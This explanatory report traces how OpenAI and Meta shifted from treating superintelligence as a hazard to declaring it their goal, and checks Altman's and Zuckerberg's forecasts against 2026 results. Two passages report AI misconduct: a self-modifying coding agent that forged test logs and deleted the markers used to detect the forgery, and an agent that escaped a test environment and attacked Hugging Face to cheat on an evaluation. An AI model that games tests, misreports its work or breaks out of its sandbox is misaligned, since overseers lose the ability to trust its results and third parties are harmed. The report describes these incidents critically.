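# Frontier AI companies' declared pursuit of superintelligence: the 2025 declarations, the calls for prohibition and the companies' answers

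## What did AI companies say they were building before 2025?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades the word was used mostly by philosophers, science fiction writers and a few researchers worried about where AI might lead. In 2025 several companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, began to use it for something they intended to build. That October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing it until two conditions are met. Judging how new the companies' goal was requires defining some terms and looking at what they had said before.

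### AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Until 2025, most of these companies described their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive work, though their definitions vary. The best-known definition is in the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that is somewhat higher than matching humans and is tied to jobs. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the Charter. According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI also agreed with Microsoft, one of its biggest investors, to define AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

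The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

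Mathematics illustrates the difference between AGI and superintelligence. A system that matches a good mathematician can read the literature, find the hole in a colleague's argument and occasionally prove a respectable theorem. If it can also do the work of a competent accountant, lawyer and engineer, it is an AGI in the ordinary sense. Under stronger definitions, a superintelligence would answer more open mathematical questions in a year than all the world's mathematicians working together, and it would outperform the world's chemists and economists in the same way. Bostrom's definition requires only that the system be much smarter than the best individual. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on the route from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), takes AGI to be about as intelligent as one median human and ASI to outperform large groups of experts.

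A program that beat every mathematician but could do nothing else would not be a superintelligence on any of these definitions, which require breadth as well as a high level of ability. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of AI ability that separates the two, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. The scale places Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at its top level, "superhuman", but only as narrow systems. The general entry at that level is artificial superintelligence, listed as "not yet achieved".

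Three more terms come up often. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, Bostrom (2009) described the extreme case, in which a "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one still, with each cycle faster than the last, until the process reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours. Companies usually mean something slower. OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that it expects AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress "within the next few years". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or do, whatever it is trying to do, for instance by running it on computers with no internet connection.

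### The word as a warning, 2015 to 2023

In 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, which he now runs, Sam Altman wrote a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called the development of "superhuman machine intelligence" "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that such a machine need not be malevolent to wipe people out. More probably, it would be indifferent to them and pursue some other goal that needed the resources they use, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. Altman recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the best thing on the subject, and cited recursive self-improvement as the reason nobody could be confident whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred.

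OpenAI began discussing superintelligence by name in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made the company famous. That February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and warned that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". It also worried that an autocratic regime might reach superintelligence first.

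A fuller treatment followed on 22 May 2023, when Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined the word as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". Within ten years, they thought, it was conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. (That is a lower bar than Bostrom's, which requires a system to be much better than the best people in practically every field.) They had three proposals:

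- The leading developers should coordinate, either inside a joint project that major governments set up or through an agreed limit on how fast the most advanced AI may improve each year.
- An international authority, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, should be able to inspect and audit any project above a certain capability or computing threshold, and to restrict what it deploys.
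- Researchers should find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three called "an open research question".

Models below the threshold, in their view, should escape this kind of regulation, licences and audits included.

Eight days later the heads of OpenAI and its main rivals signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later became head of Microsoft AI. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that neither Elon Musk nor anyone from Meta had signed.

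The sentence is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it refers to "AI" in general, doesn't mention superintelligence and doesn't ask anyone to do anything in particular. An open letter two months earlier, signed by Musk, had called for a six-month halt to the development of the next generation of models. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer suspected that the sentence's lack of detail attracted people like Altman and Amodei because it played up the power of their technology without limiting their options. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the statement was short because the core message can get lost in longer ones, and people object to small details.

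The most concrete step came on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. A footnote explained that the company wrote of superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". OpenAI also admitted, as company documents seldom do, that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Its main method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it stops working once people can no longer judge those answers.

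The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human level and use it to align its more capable successors. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people assess answers too difficult for them to check alone, and automated tools to search a model's behaviour and inner workings for signs of problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

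The team lasted less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to the promised share. One said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant "5% a year for four years". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied by describing an approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing the models then in development and less on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. Sutskever went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence Inc.

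### From hazard to aim

In September 2024 Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age", a post on a personal website, that "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", adding that it might take longer but that "we'll get there". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 to 5,000 days, or about five and a half to just under fourteen years, gives a range from early 2030 to the middle of 2038. Altman's forecast was no bolder than OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment announcement, which had said superintelligence could arrive "this decade", but its tone was different. The announcement had presented the date as a reason for urgency about control, while Altman's post, which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called a manifesto, paired it with the assurance that "Deep learning works, and we will solve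 the remaining problems."

Much of this record suggests that the companies mostly described superintelligence as a hazard to govern before 2025 and began to describe it as an aim that year. In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's long-term vision was "to build general intelligence", according to VentureBeat's *Meta is all in on open source AGI, says Zuckerberg*, and he released no slogan about anything beyond it. In May 2024 Kahn described superintelligence as a technology beyond OpenAI's stated goal. In January 2025 Altman wrote, "We are beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence", where "that" was AGI. This implies that superintelligence had not been OpenAI's aim before.

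OpenAI's 2023 documents are the hardest to classify, because they gave reasons for building superintelligence without calling it the company's goal. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is a warning, but it also called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and both "hopeful" and "scary". In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons why OpenAI was building the technology. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they believed "it would be unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", because it was getting cheaper to build, the number of builders was rising, and stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. The second reason is an argument against prohibition, made two years before the call for one,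 and it took for granted that OpenAI would be among the builders. That same week Brockman told an audience that superintelligence was the "logical conclusion" of the work on general intelligence, as Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* soon drew the obvious inference that superintelligence was already OpenAI's "real goal".

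When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, its stated goal was "to build a good AGI". Musk also expected superintelligence in five or six years, according to The Star's *Elon Musk launches AI firm xAI* (2023), and argued that a "maximally curious" superintelligence would be safe because it would find humanity more interesting than a universe without it. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reported this as a plan to build one. That is a fair reading, though Musk himself called the goal AGI.

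Two declarations from 2024 were exceptions. Safe Superintelligence Inc. stated its aim in its name. In June, Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders that its mission was the evolution of humanity through the creation of an AI "ten thousand times more intelligent than human wisdom" in about ten years. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) dismissed AGI as only as great as any human genius, and so unable to change society very much. SoftBank finances AI and owns the chip designer Arm, but Son did not promise that it would train the model itself, so his statement counts for less than a similar one from OpenAI would have. Still, it shows that a large company could already present superintelligence to its investors as a desirable goal.

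The older usage continued after 2025. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still described OpenAI's mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity". The text presents superintelligence as a danger because "a small handful of companies" might keep its power for themselves.

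## What did OpenAI's leaders declare, and how have their forecasts fared?

Altman declared that OpenAI was aiming beyond AGI near the end of *Reflections* (2025), a post that VentureBeat (2025) dated to 5 January. The post mostly looked back on ChatGPT's first two years and his brief dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023. He wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was now aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he didn't define that sense. He said superintelligent tools could speed up science "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own" and so make the world far richer, though he admitted that this "sounds like science fiction right now".

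Time noted the change immediately. It also reported an exchange on X in which someone asked Altman whether the public should have a say on whether it wants superintelligence. Altman replied "yes i really do" and said he hoped for "a lot more public debate very soon".

### The declarations after January

On 20 January, fifteen days after *Reflections*, Altman responded to rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced the rumours to teasers from OpenAI staff and to the writer Gwern Branwen, who theorised that the company's new reasoning models were producing training data for better ones and had brought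 it close to recursive self-improvement. Altman's post is consistent with *Reflections*, since knowing how to build AGI is different from having built it, but readers could understandably have taken the word "confident" in *Reflections* to mean that AGI was nearly done.

By June Altman had dropped the caution. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is AI researchers' word for the period when AI begins to improve itself. Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and said of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". Five months earlier, the company had been beginning to aim at superintelligence. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that some readers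 wondered what breakthrough lay behind the post and others accused Altman of shameless hype.

In late September Altman went to Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer and gave an interview there to Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of its newspaper *Die Welt*, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*. He came closer to a definition of superintelligence there than in any of his other declarations that year. He thought it would be very plausible within "another couple of years" for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". He also said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". TechSpot's headline presented the second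 remark as a prediction of AGI and its article presented it as a prediction of superintelligence, but the remark contains neither word as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*.

The declarations easiest to check came on 28 October 2025, in a livestream by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025). Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He said these goals were the "core thrust of our research program" (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In a recap, he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal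 for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). By then, OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure.

OpenAI's last declaration of the year was *Ten years* (2025), dated 11 December, which marked the tenth anniversary of the company's founding. In it, Altman wrote, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." He added that the company's mission was still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

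In 2025 OpenAI mainly changed how it described itself, and its forecast dates moved less. In 2023 it thought superintelligence could arrive "this decade", and the "few thousand days" of September 2024 meant roughly 2030 to 2038. In Berlin, Altman said he would be surprised not to see models that outdo people by 2030, and in December he called superintelligence nearly certain by 2035. These forecasts are consistent if he expected superintelligence around 2030, with a margin of error of five or more years.

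### Why Altman expected a gentle arrival

The argument behind the declarations starts with using AI to speed up AI research, which Altman described in *The Gentle Singularity* as the most significant use of its help to scientists. Scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, he wrote, and better models would in turn help researchers build still better ones. If researchers could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", progress would obviously speed up. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without human involvement. He also expected progress to feed on itself in two other ways, as the money AI earned paid for more data centres and robots eventually built more robots.

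Kahn found some support for the first loop in the Darwin Goedel Machine, an experiment by the researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. A coding agent read the logs of its own test runs, made one change to its own code and took the test again. The researchers kept every working version, even those that scored worse than their parents, so that the process could back out of dead ends. After 80 generations, the score on a common coding benchmark had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes improved the program around the language model but not the model itself, so the result is some way from the loop Altman had in mind. The agent also forged logs of tests it had never run, and when the researchers rewarded it for forging fewer logs, it sometimes deleted the markers they used to detect the forgeries.

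Altman also argued that progress will feel gradual to the people living through it, because it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". People marvel when a model writes a good paragraph, then start wondering when it will write a good novel, and adapt as they go. According to Time, he had made the same point in December 2024, when he predicted that after AGI there would be "a long continuation" before superintelligence.

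Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing steadily stronger systems so that developers and society learn from use, was supposed to keep society in step with AI. In *Reflections* Altman called gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe, and in *Ten years* he called it one of OpenAI's best decisions ever. He told Bloomberg in January 2025 that the only way to address long-term risks was "to ship product and learn". *The Gentle Singularity* sets a more demanding order, which starts with solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it.

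Parts of this argument conflict. If AI does compress ten years of research into one month, society will have far less time to learn from each release before the next, and the gains will no longer be gradual in any useful sense. Iterative deployment also works only if the company releases what it builds. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Less than a year later, OpenAI was publishing mathematics produced by a model that nobody outside the company could use.

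OpenAI has since qualified the argument. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it wrote that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and that the benefits of automated research did not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Pachocki went further the same day in his essay *An Alien Mind*, expressing hope that AI companies would slow down voluntarily.

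### The forecasts against the record

In *Reflections* Altman had forecast that AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to how much companies produce. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did arrive that year, but judging by OpenAI's own figures, the real difference came about a year later. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents "only in modest amounts", and until June 2026 agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. Commenting on those figures, the programmer Simon Willison said that 2026 was the year working with coding agents took off at OpenAI, as it was for nearly everyone else (Willison, 2026). If agents had barely changed the working day of the people who build them by January 2026, they can't have changed the output of many other companies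 in 2025.

Altman's forecast for 2026 has done better. He wrote that the year would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In February OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that asks AI systems for complete, checkable proofs of research-level problems. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the experts who set them found solutions. A correct answer would therefore have shown ability without adding to mathematics.

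By August the forecast had come true, at least in mathematics, months before its deadline. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results by an internal version of its Astra model on long-standing open problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The computing needed to find the ten results would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for its earlier Sol model. Anthropic and Google also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

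The third forecast, that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", isn't due yet. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Pachocki observed in September 2026 that AI models were playing a growing part in commanding robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. But industrial robots have done tasks in the real world for more than half a century, so the forecast as worded is hard to get wrong. It is informative only if Altman meant robots that can take on unfamiliar jobs, and he gave no measure of that. His remark in Berlin that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of today's economic tasks in "the not very distant future" is also hard to test, because it has no date.

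The research intern had both a date and a name, and OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal, "according to our measurements". By an intern it meant AI that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of them a few days' work for a skilled researcher. Its main evidence is how heavily its researchers now use agents:

- By mid-August 2026 the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours.
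- The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.
- Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its supply of computing had also grown a great deal.

The first figure counts the agents' running time. Kahn wrote that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each human day, and Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, pointed out that this can sound like three extra researchers. But 3.1 workdays of eight hours come to just under 25 hours, or about one agent running round the clock for each researcher at work. OpenAI has weaker evidence on how much of that time produced anything useful. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them,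 leaving out the cases where the classifier could not tell. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' work.

So the claim is plausible, but OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and measured the result. People at the company still choose the research priorities and judge the results, as they would for an intern. The harder target is set for March 2028, and its description has softened. In 2025 The Decoder reported the goal as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026 OpenAI described "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" and said it was making strong progress.

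### Does any of this count as superintelligence?

Altman's Berlin test can be applied to an unreleased OpenAI model. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model, sorted into 372 families of results, each a problem solved or advanced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or advanced roughly one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Many of the proofs come with Lean versions. A month earlier the same model had produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes.

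Whether these are "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" depends on what "cannot" means. If it means that people had tried and failed, a good part of the collection qualifies, because mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades. If it means that no group of people could have produced so much so quickly, the collection also qualifies, and the test Altman set for "another couple of years" was met in about one year.

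If "cannot" means that the discovery is beyond human reach, nothing in the collection shows it. Mathematicians can follow a proof written in ordinary mathematics, and someone might have found it next year or in 2060. This version of the test may be impossible to pass, since nobody can rerun history without the AI to see what people would have done. The only convincing case would be a proof that a computer could verify but no human could understand.

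The words "on their own" raise another doubt. The model did not choose its problems, which people had posed, often long ago, and in much of science finding the right question is harder than answering it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof can be checked without laboratory work. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. A week earlier their group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because the practice could create "a two-tier system" in which the companies leave other mathematicians behind. The group would have little reason to worry about this unless the models were very good.

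On balance, the manuscripts pass the Berlin test as most people would understand it. Altman said that such discoveries would "start to feel like" superintelligence, a standard that requires little more than what the manuscripts show.

The usual definition is much harder to meet because it requires breadth. The best evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has been testing whether AI can do its own staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving models tasks the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards they apply to human work. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The top models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

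In November Hong (2026) reported a second round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capability. On research tasks the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook which findings mattered. There too, they rated their own work above better work by people. But two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

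Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything. No model Epoch tested met that definition, since all of them fell short of the staff of one small research organisation at planning a project. Even a model that met Epoch's standard would only be level with capable professionals, which is closer to AGI.

The evidence is limited because Epoch's tasks come from a single employer and the standard was set by people whose jobs are at stake. More important, Epoch tested released models, and OpenAI had not released the model behind the October manuscripts when it published them. On 2 September Altman had told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Such a model might do better on Epoch's tasks, but it would have to improve at the kind of work where models have been weakest, and strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee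 that. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's AI can therefore count as superintelligent by Altman's remark to *Die Welt* but not by the definition that Bostrom made standard. Altman's phrase in January 2025, "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", sounds like Bostrom's meaning, but the test he gave *Die Welt* eight months later is far easier to pass.

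In July 2026 Altman used a still looser term, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman. In Jackson's view, the singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still switch them off.

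## What did Meta mean by "personal superintelligence"?

In the summer of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began using the word "superintelligence" to describe a product. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", a highly capable assistant that each person would direct towards their own goals. He offered no test for superintelligence, unlike Altman, who had offered an easy one.

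### How Meta came to the word

Meta was falling behind its competitors at the time. Its newest models, Llama 4, had done worse than expected, and critics accused it of publishing misleading benchmark figures for them. It had repeatedly delayed the largest one. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it had no "reasoning" model, meaning a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had also tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence and the AI search company Perplexity.

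Zuckerberg then turned to recruiting. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a minority stake in Scale AI, which labels the data that developers use to train models, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he was putting Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang would lead it as chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, who used to run the software site GitHub, would head products and applied research. A small new group would start on the next generation of models and try "to get to the frontier in the next year or so".

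The memo named eleven researchers hired from rivals, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the hiring felt as if someone was "breaking into our home". It is less certain how much Meta paid the researchers. Altman spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and Goldman (2025) treated offers of that size as rumour in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Some engineers received offers worth hundreds of millions, according to Business Recorder's *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026).

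Wang had already written about superintelligence, as a problem for governments. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, defined it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and compared it with nuclear weapons. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.) They urged governments to do three things:

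- Deter one another from grabbing for dominance. Any state that made an aggressive bid for it should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking its data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it already described the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, states should make clear what would trigger escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on in them.
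- Keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain a trained model and getting companies to block malicious use.
- Strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI, and make chips at home.

They rejected a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the capabilities it would halt and that nobody could verify compliance. They also rejected an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that China could see it by satellite and might attack rather than wait to be dominated. Their gravest warning was that if people started recursive self-improvement at full speed with no human involvement, losing control was "highly likely and the default". Less than five months later, Meta, which Wang had since joined, announced that its AI had begun to improve itself.

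### The letter of 30 July, claim by claim

Zuckerberg made the announcement in the first lines of his public letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*. He took questions from financial analysts the same day, and the transcript of that call (Meta, 2025) covers much of what the letter leaves out.

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no example in the letter, but on the call he said that teams had used Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what people see. He said this was "happening in low volume", and he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

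When Llama 4 improves the Facebook feed, one AI system is improving a different one, and a better feed does not make Llama 4 any better at improving feeds. The loop that leads to superintelligence needs improvements that make the system better at improving itself. The Darwin Goedel Machine came closer, since its agent rewrote its own code. Zuckerberg told analysts that self-improvement was "a very important area of research" because a system can't become smarter than people only by learning from them. This is a good reason to work on it, but "undeniable" was much too strong for the evidence he offered.

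He also wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", a month after describing it as "coming into sight". The letter never defines superintelligence, but on the call he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is at least as demanding as Bostrom's definition. Later in the same call he referred to "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it". He gave no date, though he expected the rest of the decade to be "the decisive period". He argued that at each step so far, the people with the fastest forecasts had been the most accurate. That is a reason to expect quick progress, but it doesn't show how far away superintelligence is. Meta's own models were trailing, so it had no special insight into that either.

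In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry believe superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He didn't name them. The description only partly fits OpenAI, the obvious candidate. OpenAI's Charter ties AGI to economically valuable work, but Altman had just argued in *The Gentle Singularity* for spreading superintelligence widely, which is at odds with "centrally".

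A deeper problem with the contrast is that putting people in charge of their own assistants doesn't prevent the outcome Zuckerberg warned about, because work can be automated without central planning. If a billion people each directed an assistant that outperformed any accountant, those who now employ accountants would soon stop employing them.

He wanted people to direct superintelligence "towards what they value in their own lives". He argued that 90% of people were farmers two hundred years ago, and that as technology freed them from subsistence they put the time into science, health, culture and one another, so that individual aspirations drove progress. The argument assumes that what people want is mostly harmless to others. Wang and his co-authors had spent pages on people whose aims are harmful, such as a small group that wants to make a pathogen, but Zuckerberg said only that superintelligence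 would "raise novel safety concerns". On the call, he also predicted that people without AI glasses, or some other way to interact with AI, would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" to colleagues and competitors. That would pressure people to adopt the technology, which is hard to reconcile with empowering them.

### Could an assistant on smart glasses be a superintelligence?

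Glasses are an important part of Meta's plan. Zuckerberg expects devices that "see what we see, hear what we hear" to become people's main computers. A system that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence could still talk to people through glasses, because the model can run in a data centre while the glasses serve as its camera, microphone and speaker.

The letter describes an assistant that helps users achieve their goals, create things, have adventures, "be a better friend" and become who they want to be. Most of that depends on knowing the user well. A capable secretary who had worked for someone for twenty years could do much of it, so the job falls short of every standard definition of superintelligence.

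The effects Meta predicts are also too modest for the word "superintelligence". If Meta built AI that surpassed human intelligence in every way and gave it to billions of people, each of them would have a better scientist, lawyer and hacker than any now alive. It's hard to believe that the main result would be less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", as the letter says. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that if only one nation had superintelligence, it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs.

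Zuckerberg was therefore using "superintelligence" in two ways. He gave investors the usual definition, but "personal superintelligence" is the name of a product that requires much less ability. By April 2026, Meta was describing the product without specifying any level of ability. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes personal superintelligence as "an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere".

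### The sentence about open source

The sentence in the letter that mattered most to other developers was Zuckerberg's statement that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Anyone can download, run and alter an open model, and Meta had released its best models this way more readily than most large technology companies. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, compared the sentence with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would stop power from concentrating in a few companies.

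When asked about it on the call, Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never opened everything. He said some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He also said "real superintelligence" would bring new safety concerns, which is the only reason for holding models back that the letter mentions.

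Meta's next important model, Muse Spark, was closed. It was the new laboratory's first product and came out on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design". It was neither a superintelligence nor too big for others to run, so competition is the more likely reason Meta closed it.

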